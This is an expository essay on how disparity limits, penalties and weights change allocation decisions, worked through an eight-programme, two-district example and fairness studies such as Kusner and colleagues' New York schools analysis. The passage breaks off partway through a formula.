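# Total benefit and limits on group disparity in allocation decisions

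## What is being traded against what?

An allocation decision determines which people, places or programmes receive a scarce resource, for example which patients get an operation, which villages get a clinic or which schools get money for extra courses. A natural rule is to choose whatever does the most good in total. That rule can leave one group of people far behind another, because the same money often does more good in one place than elsewhere. Some decision-makers therefore add a disparity limit, which is the largest gap between groups they will accept. Such a limit can never raise the largest achievable total benefit, and it often lowers it. Moral philosophers, welfare economists and operations researchers (who study how to get the most out of limited means) have all studied this trade-off. More recently, computer scientists who study fairness in automated decisions have too.

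A decision-maker has a budget and must choose among candidate units. A unit is whatever the resource goes to, such as a person, a school or a programme, and each one has a cost and an expected benefit. The people whom the units affect belong to groups, which may be districts, income classes, races or anything else the decision-maker has reason to compare. Without the groups, this is the knapsack problem of computer science, where each item has a weight and a value and the aim is to fill a bag of fixed capacity with the most valuable load. *Group Fairness for Knapsack Problems* (Patel, Khan and Louis, 2020) adds groups to this problem. One of its examples is a government that has project proposals from agriculture, education and defence, each with a cost and a social impact, and wants to treat every sector fairly. In *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (2025), the units are new health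 posts, the groups are regions such as Afar and Somali, and the benefit is the health coverage that the posts add over five years.

### Eight programmes, two districts

A hypothetical agency can fund up to four of eight programmes that cost the same. Four serve district A and four serve district B, and the two districts have equal populations. Each programme's expected benefit is the number of lives it would save.

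| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| District B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Total benefit here means the lives saved in both districts together, and the gap is the difference between the lives saved in A and in B. Funding all four programmes in A saves 34 lives, more than any other selection. The gap is also 34, since B gets nothing. The agency need not have considered districts to choose this. It ranked the programmes and funded them in order until the money ran out. The cut-off fell between a programme in A that saves seven lives and one in B that saves six, so a difference of one life between two programmes left B with no funding.

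Real decisions are harder than the agency's because costs vary and benefits are estimates, sometimes poor ones. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares two common policies, helping the people at highest risk and helping the people who would gain most. The second generally produced better outcomes, but real datasets can contain too little information to show who would gain most, which helps explain why the first stays popular. Real decisions can also involve far more options. The agency could check by hand all 163 ways to fund four programmes or fewer, but nobody could check every possible selection from a few thousand households.

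### Limit, penalty, weight

If the agency dislikes the gap, it can account for it in the decision with a limit, a penalty or a weight. These three are easiest to compare on a single pair of plans. One plan funds the four programmes in A. The other replaces the weakest of these with B's best programme and saves 33 lives, 27 in A and 6 in B, a gap of 21.

A limit forbids every plan whose gap exceeds a set size. The agency then takes the largest total among the plans that remain. If the limit is 25 lives, the all-A plan is out and the mixed plan is the best one left. (A tighter limit would rule out the mixed plan as well, and the selection would change again.)

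A penalty lowers a plan's score for each unit of gap. If the penalty is a tenth of a life for each life of gap, the all-A plan scores 34 minus 3.4, or 30.6, and the mixed plan scores 33 minus 2.1, or 30.9, so the mixed plan is narrowly better. A penalty does not rule out any plan, though, and a large enough total can make up for any gap.

A weight makes benefits to one group count for more, but the calculation does not include the gap between the groups. If each life saved in B counts one and a half times, the all-A plan still scores 34, while the mixed plan scores 27 plus 9, or 36.

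All three devices lead to the mixed plan, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. Suppose every programme in A saved twice as many lives, so that the all-A plan saved 68. With the same penalty or the same weight, the agency would go back to funding A alone, because the extra lives saved there would outweigh a modest preference for B. With the limit still at 25 lives, it could save at most 47. A penalty or a weight sets the rate at which the agency will give up lives to narrow the gap, without capping the gap itself. An agency that chooses a limit caps the gap but may not know in advance how many lives it will give up to stay within it, which seems to me the most important practical difference between them.

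The formal literature mostly treats limits and penalties as two ways of using the same measure of unfairness. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) gives the general method, which is to either add the measure to the objective or cap it with an upper bound. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, also treat the two forms as convertible. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, make the link exact by writing a limit as a penalty that is zero if a plan complies and infinite if it does not.

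A decision-maker can combine the devices. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) studies free rides to court for a public defender's clients. Its formula gives extra weight to clients who often encounter the police, because they are more likely to be jailed for missing a court date, and subtracts a penalty whenever average spending on a group differs from average spending on everyone. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) requires that the shares of two groups receiving the resource differ by no more than M. It makes an exception when everyone in the disadvantaged group who would benefit is already getting the resource, since the limit could then do nothing more for them.

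Economists have used weights for longer, usually in a subtler form than a fixed multiplier. The standard method is to use a function that rises more and more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. Liang and Lu use the square root. Two people with 2 units each score an average of about 1.41, while two people with 1 and 3 units score about 1.37, so the equal split scores higher although the totals are the same. Applying the same function to each group's average welfare favors equality between groups.

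Liang and Lu show that a decision-maker with such a function and one with a limit need not agree. In their example, a population consists of two equal groups, and a doctor can see only which group a patient belongs to. In the first group, 80% need a treatment, and in the second, 80% do not. The welfare-minded doctor treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and is right about 80% of the patients in each, so the groups do equally well. But a common fairness rule requires equal treatment rates among people with the same need, whatever their group, and this doctor can meet it only by treating both groups at the same rate. The share of correct decisions then averages 50%, whatever that rate is. Loosening the rule does not help much, because the welfare-minded plan has the largest possible gap in treatment and no gap in welfare. "The gap" is therefore unclear unless one specifies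 what is being compared between the groups. In the eight-programme case, it is always lives saved.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor guarantees each group or unit a minimum. It is easy to confuse with a limit because the two give the same answer in simple cases. If the agency promises each district at least six lives saved, it ends up with the mixed plan, just as it does with a limit of 25. If the benefits in A double again, however, the floor still allows three programmes in A and one in B, which save 54 lives in A and 6 in B, because a floor does not restrict the gap between districts.

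Patel and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum for each group on the number of units chosen, the money spent or the benefit produced. When the bounds are on the number of units, their method satisfies every bound and gets as close as desired to the highest possible total benefit. When the bounds are on money or benefit, even finding a selection that satisfies all of them is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as the list of units grows. Their methods for those cases may violate a bound by a small margin, because units can't be divided and don't always fit between the bounds.

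A ceiling can also apply to one unit at a time, which makes it a different kind of rule. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a housing subsidy that pays for a move to a neighbourhood with good transport. There is money for one of two candidates, one from the majority group and one from a minority. The subsidy raises a person's income over the next ten years by $100,000, or by $150,000 for someone from the majority group because of discrimination. Subsidising the majority candidate therefore gives the larger total, even if the minority candidate is better qualified.

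Kusner and colleagues then ask what the same person, with the same subsidy, could expect to earn as a member of the other group. The majority candidate could expect to earn $50,000 less. That difference is the candidate's counterfactual privilege, the part of an expected outcome that a causal model attributes to group membership. If the ceiling on it is $40,000, the agency may not give the subsidy to the majority candidate, so it goes to the minority candidate, and the total gain falls from $150,000 to $100,000. The rule compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person, without comparing the two candidates or adding up what each group receives. It therefore depends on a causal model, unlike a limit on lives saved per district.

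### Why the largest total favours one group

In the eight-programme case, the better programmes are in group A by assumption. In practice, groups differ in cost, benefit and need, and these differences do not always favour the same group.

Cost is the clearest cause of disparity. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records of 22,283 cases from the public defender's office of Santa Clara County, California, to simulate a policy that gives rides to the clients whose chance of appearing in court rises most per dollar. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients, so their rides tend to cost more. As a result, with a budget of about $80,000, the policy spent an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, even though race played no part in its aim.

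Groups with the same costs can still benefit differently. In a second exercise, the same researchers invented two groups with identical costs and rates of appearance, and assumed only that rides helped one group less. Maximizing the number of appearances again conflicted with equal spending.

Need is different from benefit, though people often use the words interchangeably. In Chen and Hooker's medical triage example, each patient has some expected quantity of healthy life without treatment, and treatment adds some further quantity. Need concerns the first quantity and benefit the second, so a patient can be very badly off and still gain little. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026) makes the same distinction for Dibao, China's cash assistance for poor households. The poorest often have the most urgent claim but may not be the most likely to leave poverty soon.

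The best evidence here on how much the most deprived households differ from those with the most to gain comes from a cash transfer programme in rural Kenya. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) used data on 4,749 eligible households from an experiment to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then split the sample in half twice, once by each prediction. Without the transfer, the most deprived half would consume 45% less per person than the half with the most to gain, but the transfer raised consumption 64% more in the high-gain half than in the most deprived half. Larger households both gained more and fared better without help. Households with middle-aged heads tended to gain most, while those headed by the young or the old were more often deprived. On an index of food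 security, however, the more deprived households seemed to gain more, though the researchers suspect that the index distorts the comparison between large and small households. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing households by deprivation alone makes sense only for a planner with an extreme preference for redistribution. That conclusion depends on a judgement about how much weight to give the poorest, and others may reasonably judge differently.

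All of these causes act together in child health. *Understanding the determinants of the complex interplay between cost-effectiveness and equitable impact* (Chopra, Campbell and Rudan, 2012) divides a population into fifths by wealth and compares the effect of a pneumonia vaccine across them. The vaccine might prevent 50% to 60% of pneumonia deaths under ideal conditions, but only 20% to 30% among the poorest, where vaccines spoil on the way and children miss doses. However, pneumonia causes up to 40% of child deaths in the poorest fifth, compared with around 10% in the richest, and the poorest children also have a higher overall death rate.

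Suppose 1,000 children die in the richest fifth of a population and 2,000 in the poorest, and pneumonia causes 100 of the deaths among the rich and 800 among the poor. If a vaccine prevents 55% of the pneumonia deaths among the rich and 25% among the poor, it saves 55 rich children and 200 poor children. Vaccinating the poorest fifth then saves more lives for the same money, unless it costs more than about 3.6 times as much as vaccinating the richest. The comparison could easily go the other way for a treatment for congenital abnormalities, which cause a larger share of deaths among the rich. Working out which group would be favoured by maximizing the total benefit therefore requires evidence about the particular case.

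Sometimes the plan that saves the most lives also narrows the gap in child deaths, so an agency does not have to choose between the two aims. Chopra, Balaji and colleagues (2023), in *Global health economics*, recall the dilemma that prompted their work: should $1 million save 100 well-off children in the capital or 90 of the poorest in remote areas? That dilemma did not arise when Waters, Theodoratou and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing community case management strategies to achieve equitable reduction of childhood pneumonia*, modelled antibiotic treatment for pneumonia in five countries. In Nigeria, treating a child cost $3.11 in the poorest fifth and $1.70 in the richest, but treating the poorest was still the better investment. In Peru, $1 million spent on the poorest saved 7,191 lives, against 5,209 if coverage expanded along its existing pattern. The margin in Bangladesh was much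 smaller, 3,254 against 3,110, and could plausibly reverse because the model's delivery cost estimates rely on a single unpublished report from Pakistan. UNICEF's *Narrowing the Gaps* (2017), which covers 51 countries, also estimates that $1 million prevents nearly twice as many deaths among the poorest children as among the rest.

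## What happens to the selection as the disparity limit is tightened?

When the plan with the largest total leaves one group far behind, the disparity limit determines how far a decision-maker has to depart from that plan. The agency can choose up to four of eight programmes, which would save 10, 9, 8 and 7 lives in district A and 6, 5, 4 and 3 in district B. This example is small enough to work through at every level of the limit.

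### Counting programmes and counting lives

Suppose the agency limits the difference between the numbers of programmes it funds in the two districts. At a limit of 4, it still funds all four programmes in A and saves 34 lives. At a limit of 2, it funds three programmes in A and one in B and saves 33. At a limit of zero, or parity, it funds two in each district and saves 30, of which 19 are in A and 11 in B. Within each district, it always funds the programmes that save the most lives. If it funded A's 8-life programme but not its 9-life programme, it could swap them and save one more life without changing the count in either district.

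That argument does not hold when the limit applies to lives saved, because a swap within one district then changes the gap. The table gives the best plan at every level of this limit and identifies each programme by the number of lives it saves.

| Limit on the gap in lives | Funded in A | Funded in B | Lives saved in A | Lives saved in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 or more | 10, 9, 8, 7 | none | 34 | 0 | 34 |
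| 21 to 33 | 10, 9, 8 | 6 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| 20 | 10, 9, 7 | 6 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| 19 | 10, 8, 7 | 6 | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| 8 to 18 | 10, 9 | 6, 5 | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| 7 | 10, 8 | 6, 5 | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| 6 | 10, 7 (or 9, 8) | 6, 5 | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| 5 | 9, 7 | 6, 5 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| 4 | 8, 7 | 6, 5 | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| 3 | 10 | 6, 4, 3 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 5, 4, 3 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 1 | 10 | 6, 5 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
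| 0 | 10 | 6, 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

(At a limit of exactly 18, the agency could also save 30 lives by funding A's 9, 8 and 7 and B's 6.) These plans make up the frontier, the set of allocations whose total benefit cannot increase without widening the gap.

Tightening the limit to 8 does roughly what the agency wanted. B goes from no lives saved to 11, and the total falls by only four. Between 8 and 4, the agency narrows the gap by replacing programmes in A with less effective ones that cost the same. At a limit of 4, it funds the programmes in A that save 8 and 7 lives instead of those that save 10 and 9. Four more people in A die and no one else in B is saved, which is what moral philosophers who object to levelling down have in mind.

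At a limit of 3, the number of lives saved in A falls by another five, while the number in B rises by two to 13, its highest at any limit. B is now ahead, so the agency can narrow the gap further only by saving fewer lives in B. At a limit of 2 it passes over B's best programme, and at 1 and 0 it leaves a slot unused, although every remaining programme would save lives. At parity, each group has 10 lives saved, which is one fewer for B and nine fewer for A than at a limit of 8.

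Some of this happens because the limit applies in both directions. If the agency only required that A be no more than three lives ahead of B, it would fund A's 10 and B's 6, 5 and 4, and save 25 lives, 10 in A and 15 in B. It would choose the same plan if it replaced the limit with a floor of 13 lives saved in B. Compared with the two-sided limit of 3, this plan saves two more lives in B and as many in A. That is a Pareto improvement between the districts, since one does better and neither does worse, but not between individuals, because the agency funds B's 5 instead of its smallest programme and the people the smallest programme would have saved are worse off.

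An agency that adopted the limit for B's sake therefore has a good reason to prefer the floor. An agency that would mind as much if A were behind has less reason to prefer it, because the gap under the floor is five lives. A one-sided limit also doesn't change the selections in the rows from 7 to 4, where A is still ahead and the agency funds its weaker programmes.

### The price of a limit

The totals in the table fall unevenly. Tightening the limit from 18 to 8 does not change the total, while tightening it from 4 to 3 lowers the total by three lives. The pattern is more regular if the agency only ever swaps its weakest funded programme in A for the best unfunded one in B. The first swap replaces a programme that saves seven lives with one that saves six, so the total falls by one life and A's lead over B falls by 13. The next three swaps replace 8 with 5, 9 with 4 and 10 with 3. They lower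 the total by three, five and seven lives, and each reduces the lead by another 13. Each life taken off A's lead therefore lowers the total by 1/13 of a life in the first swap, then by 3/13, 5/13 and 7/13.

These prices translate into weights. Let A and B stand for the lives saved in each district, and suppose that the agency subtracts m lives from a plan's score for every life by which A leads. It then maximises

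A + B − m(A − B) = (1 − m)A + (1 + m)B.

When m is below 1, dividing the whole score by (1 − m) doesn't change which plan comes out best. The score becomes A + B × (1 + m)/(1 − m), so a penalty of m has the same effect as giving each life in B a weight of (1 + m)/(1 − m). With m at 1/13, the weight is 14/12, or 7/6. The other three penalties give weights of 8/5, 9/4 and 10/3, which are the ratios of the programmes that change places.

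| Weight on a life saved in B | Penalty m | Lives saved in A | Lives saved in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 7/6 | below 1/13 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| 7/6 to 8/5 | 1/13 to 3/13 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| 8/5 to 9/4 | 3/13 to 5/13 | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| 9/4 to 10/3 | 5/13 to 7/13 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| above 10/3 | above 7/13 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The implied weight of a plan is how many times more a benefit to one group must count than an equal benefit to the other for that plan to come out best. An agency that funds two programmes in each district acts as if a life in B were worth between 1.6 and 2.25 lives in A. A critic who finds 1.6 too high has a specific reason to reject the plan.

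The second table has no row for the plan that funds A's 8 and 7. Giving up four lives in A to narrow the gap by four, with no gain to B, is worthwhile only if each life of gap counts for at least one life saved, so m must be at least 1. The weight on A, (1 − m), is then zero or negative, and if it is negative, the agency counts each life it saves in A as a loss.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in an algorithm that learns from past records when to send patients a reminder to pick up a prescription. Women in the data picked up more often than men, and a policy trained only to raise pickups widened the gap, so the researchers set a limit on it. Their algorithm raises a multiplier, λ, when the gap exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. It weights the group behind by 1 + λ and the group ahead by 1 − λ, so it is in effect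 searching for m. The researchers note that if a weight turns negative, the algorithm is explicitly harming one group to achieve fairness, and they suggest capping λ.

Researchers can also infer the weights from a real programme. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) did this in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* for PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico. They used experimental data to estimate how much different households gained in consumption, child health and school attendance, then looked for the weights that best reproduced the programme's ranking of households. The programme was more likely to include indigenous households, but these households gained so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with weighting them 11.7% lower than other households. The ranking was also consistent with weighting households 5.7% higher for each additional member and 32.8%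 lower if the head had a high school education.

A group can therefore receive more than others and still have a lower implied weight, so a count of who gets the resource is poor evidence about whom the decision-maker favours. A weakness of the method, which Björkegren and his co-authors acknowledge, is that it assumes policymakers place no value on outcomes left out of the calculation. The preferences it infers from a programme with an unmeasured aim will therefore look strange.

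Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, study a family of scores that includes the square root that Liang and Lu use. Each party's benefit u contributes u^(1−α)/(1−α), where α measures the decision-maker's aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the score is the total benefit. As α grows, the worst-off party counts for more, and in the limit only that party's benefit matters.

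If each district in the eight-programme case counts as one party, the agency funds programmes only in A while α is below about 0.06, adds one programme in B when α is between about 0.06 and 0.47, and funds two in each district at any higher value. It never chooses the plans in the lower part of the first table, because any score that rises with each district's benefit is higher for benefits of 19 and 11 than for 15 and 11. It also never reaches parity in lives, however large α becomes, so an agency that requires a particular gap can't rely on this method.

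### Drawing lots for the last slot

At parity the agency saved 20 lives and left a slot empty. It can save many more lives on average if it fills one slot by lottery. Suppose it funds A's 10 and B's 6 and 5 for certain, and gives the fourth slot to A's 9 with probability 5/13 or to B's 4 with probability 8/13. The expected number of lives saved is 10 + 9 × 5/13 for A and 11 + 4 × 8/13 for B. These are equal, at about 13.5 each, so the expected gap is zero and the expected total is 26.9.

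The lottery chooses between two plans from the tables, one that saves 19 lives in A and 11 in B and one that saves 10 in A and 15 in B. It does better on average than parity without a lottery, and it also leaves neither district worse off whichever plan is drawn, because at least 10 lives are saved in A and at least 11 in B.

Lotteries also smooth the steps in the first table. At a limit of 4 on the expected gap, the agency can expect to save 28.5 lives instead of 26, and at a limit of 3 it can expect to save 28.1 instead of 23. Lowering the limit by one life reduces the expected number of lives saved by 1/13 while the limit is between 34 and 21, by 3/13 between 21 and 8, and by 5/13 from 8 down to zero, the same rates as before. With lotteries, the agency knows exactly how much the next step will reduce the expected number of lives saved, and that this reduction never gets smaller as the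 limit tightens.

We can see why a limit and a weight lead to the same plans once lotteries are allowed by plotting each plan as a point on a graph, with the lives saved in A on one axis and the lives saved in B on the other. Without lotteries, the agency can choose only these separate points, but with them it can also reach every point on a straight line between two plans, and so the whole area that the outermost points enclose. Choosing by a weight is like pushing a ruler outwards at a fixed angle until it is about to leave this area. The ruler will usually be touching a single corner, though at certain angles it lies flat along an edge.

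A limit on A's lead is a line across the same area, and the best plan within the limit lies where this line crosses the outer edge. That point is between two corners. At the weight that makes those corners equally good, every mixture of them is equally good too, so the best plan within the limit is also a best plan for that weight. For parity the weight is 9/4, the ratio of the two programmes in the draw. The two methods are not quite equivalent, because the limit determines the odds, while an agency that used only the weight would be indifferent between all the mixtures.

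In general, if the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, every efficient outcome is best for some choice of weights. This result is standard in the mathematics of decisions with several objectives, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives it as a theorem. Without lotteries, the set is usually not convex. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls an efficient outcome "supported" if some choice of weights selects it and "unsupported" if none does.

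A limit on the gap between districts can select plans that no weighting of their benefits would. Suppose that an agency has only three plans, which save 10 lives in A and none in B, 4 in each, or none in A and 10 in B. If a life in B counts for at least as much as a life in A, the third plan scores higher than the middle one. If it counts for less, the first plan does. No weight therefore selects the middle plan, but any limit from 0 to 9 does. *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem* (2023) explains, for a problem in network design, that decision-makers who limit one objective and maximise the other can reach both the outcomes that some weight selects and those that none does. In the eight-programme case, the plans at limits of 20, 19, 3, 2 and 1 are unsupported, meaning that no penalty on the size of the gap selects them. The agency loses nothing by missing these five,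 however, because for each of them another plan is better for one district and no worse for the other.

In economics, *Optimally Interpolating between Ex-Ante Fairness and Welfare* (2023) traces the idea of working out fractional shares and then awarding them by lottery to a 1979 paper by Hylland and Zeckhauser. Lotteries also make the best policy easier to compute. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues let a policy give each type of person a probability of receiving help, which turns the search into a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. With 1,000 types of people, ten groups and five possible actions, free software solved it in one or two seconds.

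The main objection to a lottery is that even when the expected gap is zero, the actual gap is not. After the draw, either A is ahead by eight lives or B is ahead by five. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) argues that a randomised allocation should be fair both before and after the draw, since neither guarantee seems sufficient alone. If the agency requires an expected gap of zero and a gap of no more than 4 after the draw, the best it can do is toss a coin between a plan that saves 15 in A and 11 in B and one that saves 10 in A and 14 in B. Each district can then expect 12.5 lives saved. The total of 25 is about two lives below the unrestricted lottery and five above parity without a lottery. An agency that makes the same decision every year can more simply fund A's 9 in five years out of every thirteen and B's 4 in the other eight.

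Uncertainty about the benefits themselves raises a similar problem, and drawing lots does not remove it. In an example from *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026), two fishers, one who wants only tuna and one who wants only salmon, divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds each yield 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third is unexplored, and for each fish there is a 1% chance that it holds 1,000 tons and a 99% chance that it holds none. If one fisher takes both known grounds and the other takes the unexplored one, each can expect 10 tons, but the chance that neither will envy the other afterwards is less than 1%. If each takes a known ground and one of them also takes the unexplored one, their expected catches are unequal, but the chance of no envy is 99%.

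The example is deliberately extreme. Igarashi and Oh show that for better-behaved quantities, such as ordinary daily catches, a split that is fair in expectation also has the best chance of turning out fair. The agency therefore gets much less assurance from a limit on expected lives when a programme's benefit depends on a rare event.

### A separate cut-off for each group

Without a limit, the agency applies one cut-off to all the programmes. With a weight on district B, it still ranks them together, but by weighted lives. At a weight of 9/4, a programme rated 4 in district B scores 9, the same as a programme rated 9 in district A. A single cut-off of 9 on the weighted scale is therefore equivalent to unweighted cut-offs of 9 in district A and 4 in district B.

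With only eight programmes the pattern is hard to see, because each one takes a quarter of the budget. Suppose each programme is split into a hundred small ones, each expected to save a hundredth as many lives, and the agency can fund 400 of them. To come close to parity in lives saved, it funds 138 in A and 262 in B, which are expected to save 13.42 and 13.48 lives. In A it funds all the programmes that save 0.10 lives and some of those that save 0.09. In B it funds programmes that save as few as 0.04. The total is 26.9, as with the lottery, but the agency hardly needs to choose at random. It also never passes over a better programme for a worse one in the same district.

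This is because slots are scarce. The agency uses the fewest slots to save a given number of lives in A if it starts from the top of A's list, which leaves the most slots for B.

Researchers have proved several versions of this result for decisions about people. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) covers the decision whether to detain a defendant before trial, where the benefit is the violent crime that detention prevents. Without any fairness rule, the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds a single cut-off. If judges must detain the same proportion of each racial group, the best policy is to detain the riskiest people in each group up to that proportion.

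If the groups must be detained at equal rates, their cut-offs differ wherever their distributions of risk differ. In data from Broward County, Florida, a single cut-off that detained 30% of all defendants would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones, so equal rates would require a higher cut-off for black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that it makes no difference whether a decision-maker attaches a cost to each detention or fixes the number of people to detain, which is close to a fixed budget.

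If the limit allows some disparity, the best rule still sets a cut-off for each group, and *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives those cut-offs for limits on the difference in selection rates. If the unrestricted rule is already within the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise, the best rule moves each group's cut-off away from the common one by an amount that depends on the size of the group. Suppose the group with the lower selection rate has 100 members and the other has 900. To narrow the gap by one percentage point, a decision-maker can select one more person from the small group or turn away nine from the large one. The combination that loses the least benefit is the one where narrowing the gap slightly further would lose the same amount through either group, so the small group's cut-off moves nine times as far. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity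 Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of disparity measures.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) gives the most general version so far. In its setting, a decision-maker says yes or no to each person without knowing the outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Each person has a probability of success, and both the decision-maker and the person gain or lose something in each of the four possible cases (yes or no, success or failure). The measure of fairness can be any single score calculated from the groups' average benefits, such as the gap between them or the average benefit of the worst-off group.

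Wilms and Heitz prove that at every level of the limit, from no limit to full parity, every rule on the frontier consists of one cut-off per group on the probability of success. They somewhat overstate the novelty of covering partial limits, given the two earlier results. Their real advance is the range of fairness measures the theorem covers, which includes harms as well as benefits and aims other than equality.

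The theorem assumes that the decision-maker may treat groups differently, which the law may prohibit. Leaving group membership out of the data does not necessarily prevent different treatment. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing algorithm that predicts from US census records whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and that trades accuracy against the gap in selection rates. The algorithm had no access to group membership, but when they reconstructed its decisions at a gap of 0.05, they found a lower cut-off for one group and a higher one for the other, only somewhat blurred. Other features in the records presumably served as a substitute for group membership. Wilms and Heitz call this observation from one algorithm and one dataset anecdotal, but they reasonably ask whether the law should treat such a system differently from one with explicit separate cut-offs.

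Some people object to any sharp cut-off because it can give opposite answers to two loan applicants with nearly identical finances. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a rule under which similar people must have similar chances of selection. The best policy must then randomise among people near the cut-off, and total benefit falls somewhat because some people just below the line are selected and some just above it are not. This use of chance differs from the agency's lottery, and it does not protect against a gap between groups.

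### When the best rule prefers the weaker candidate

Wilms and Heitz show that on the frontier, the cut-off for one of the groups can be an upper limit instead of the usual lower limit. The decision-maker then selects the people in that group with the lowest probability of success and rejects those with the highest.

This can't happen if selection benefits everyone selected, or if the limit applies to the plain selection rate. It can happen when selection harms some of the people selected. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves the lives of patients who have a disease but causes severe side effects in those who don't. A sick patient gains 1 from treatment and a healthy one loses 1, so treatment harms a patient on average if their probability of being sick is below one half. The decision-maker gains 1 for each sick patient treated but loses only 0.5 for each healthy one.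 Without a limit, it therefore treats everyone whose probability is above one third, including patients between one third and one half, who lose on average.

As the limit tightens, the decision-maker has to narrow the gap in average benefit between the two groups. In the group that is behind, the decision-maker raises the cut-off, which spares people whom treatment would probably have harmed. In the group that is ahead, the decision-maker lowers the average benefit in whatever way loses the least. Treating someone who is certainly healthy lowers that group's benefit by 1, and the decision-maker loses 0.5. Refusing treatment to someone who is certainly sick also lowers it by 1, but the decision-maker loses 1. The decision-maker therefore begins by treating more and more healthy people. Once everybody in the group is being treated, the benefit can be lowered further only by withholding treatment.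 For a given reduction in benefit, the decision-maker loses least by withholding it from those most likely to be sick.

In the simulated population, this point comes at a gap of 0.18. Below that, the optimal rule for the better-off group is to treat everyone except the patients who most need treatment. No sensible doctor would accept such a rule, so the fact that it is optimal is a strong argument against combining that objective with that limit.

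Other measures produce the same reversal without any harm to the people selected. One common requirement is that the success rate among those selected be the same in every group. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) shows that under this requirement it can be optimal to select the "worst" members of a group and omit the most promising. For example, a court might do best to release the defendants in one group who are most likely to reoffend.

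*Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) describes a university that admits women more strictly than men, so its female students graduate at a higher rate. The law requires similar rates, and the university wants to admit as few extra students as possible. To take invented numbers, suppose 72% of the men and 36 of the 40 women (90%) graduate. The university could lower its standard for women and admit 60 more, each with a 60% chance of graduating, which would bring the women's expected rate down to 72 out of 100. It could also reach 72% with only 10 extra students, by admitting women who are certain to drop out, since 36 out of 50 would then graduate.

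Cherry-picking means choosing weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same group. Researchers had mostly regarded it as a trick used by people who want to comply with a fairness requirement in name only. Favier and Calders prove that, for many fairness measures, an honest search for the best selection rule also leads to cherry-picking. Someone who asks a computer for the best rule under a disparity limit may therefore get a cherry-picking rule without noticing.

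The limit also rewards the agency for funding A's weaker programmes, the 8 and 7, over its 10 and 9, but the cause is different. The agency has only a few large programmes, and no combination of the better ones fits within a limit of 4. If it can draw lots, or choose from hundreds of small programmes, it goes back to funding the best programmes in each district first. The doctor and the university would still select their weaker candidates with a million people to choose from, because the cause there is what the limit measures.

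## How did one limit change which New York schools were chosen?

The limits in the eight-programme case compare one district with another. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva applied a different kind of limit, a ceiling on each unit's counterfactual privilege, to funding for New York City's public high schools. They published the study as a preprint in 2018 and in revised form at a machine learning conference in 2019, with somewhat different results. Their housing subsidy example is the simplest case of the method.

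In the preprint, Kusner and colleagues write a person's income over the next ten years, in thousands of dollars, as

Y = X + 100Z + 50(Z × W) + U.

X stands for professional qualifications. Z is 1 for someone who gets the subsidy and 0 otherwise, W is 1 for a member of the majority group and 0 otherwise, and U represents chance and averages zero. The subsidy adds 150 to the majority candidate's income and 100 to the minority candidate's. The extra 50 is the majority candidate's counterfactual privilege, which must stay strictly below the limit, τ (tau). The subsidy therefore moves to the minority candidate if τ is 50 or less, and otherwise stays where it is.

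Kusner and colleagues write that maximising the total favours the majority candidate as long as the minority candidate's lead in qualifications is worth less than 50. This condition is unnecessary. Each candidate's qualifications count towards the total whoever gets the subsidy, so only the 150 and the 100 affect the choice. The condition would suit an agency that wanted the recipient to end up with the highest possible income, since that agency would compare X + 100 for the minority candidate with X + 150 for the majority candidate. An agency that maximises the total favours the majority candidate however much better qualified the minority candidate is, so the example supports their point more strongly than they claim.

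### The rule for many units

Let z be the full list of decisions, with zᵢ equal to 1 if unit i gets the resource and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the number of units that the budget covers. The decision-maker chooses z to maximise

Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ]

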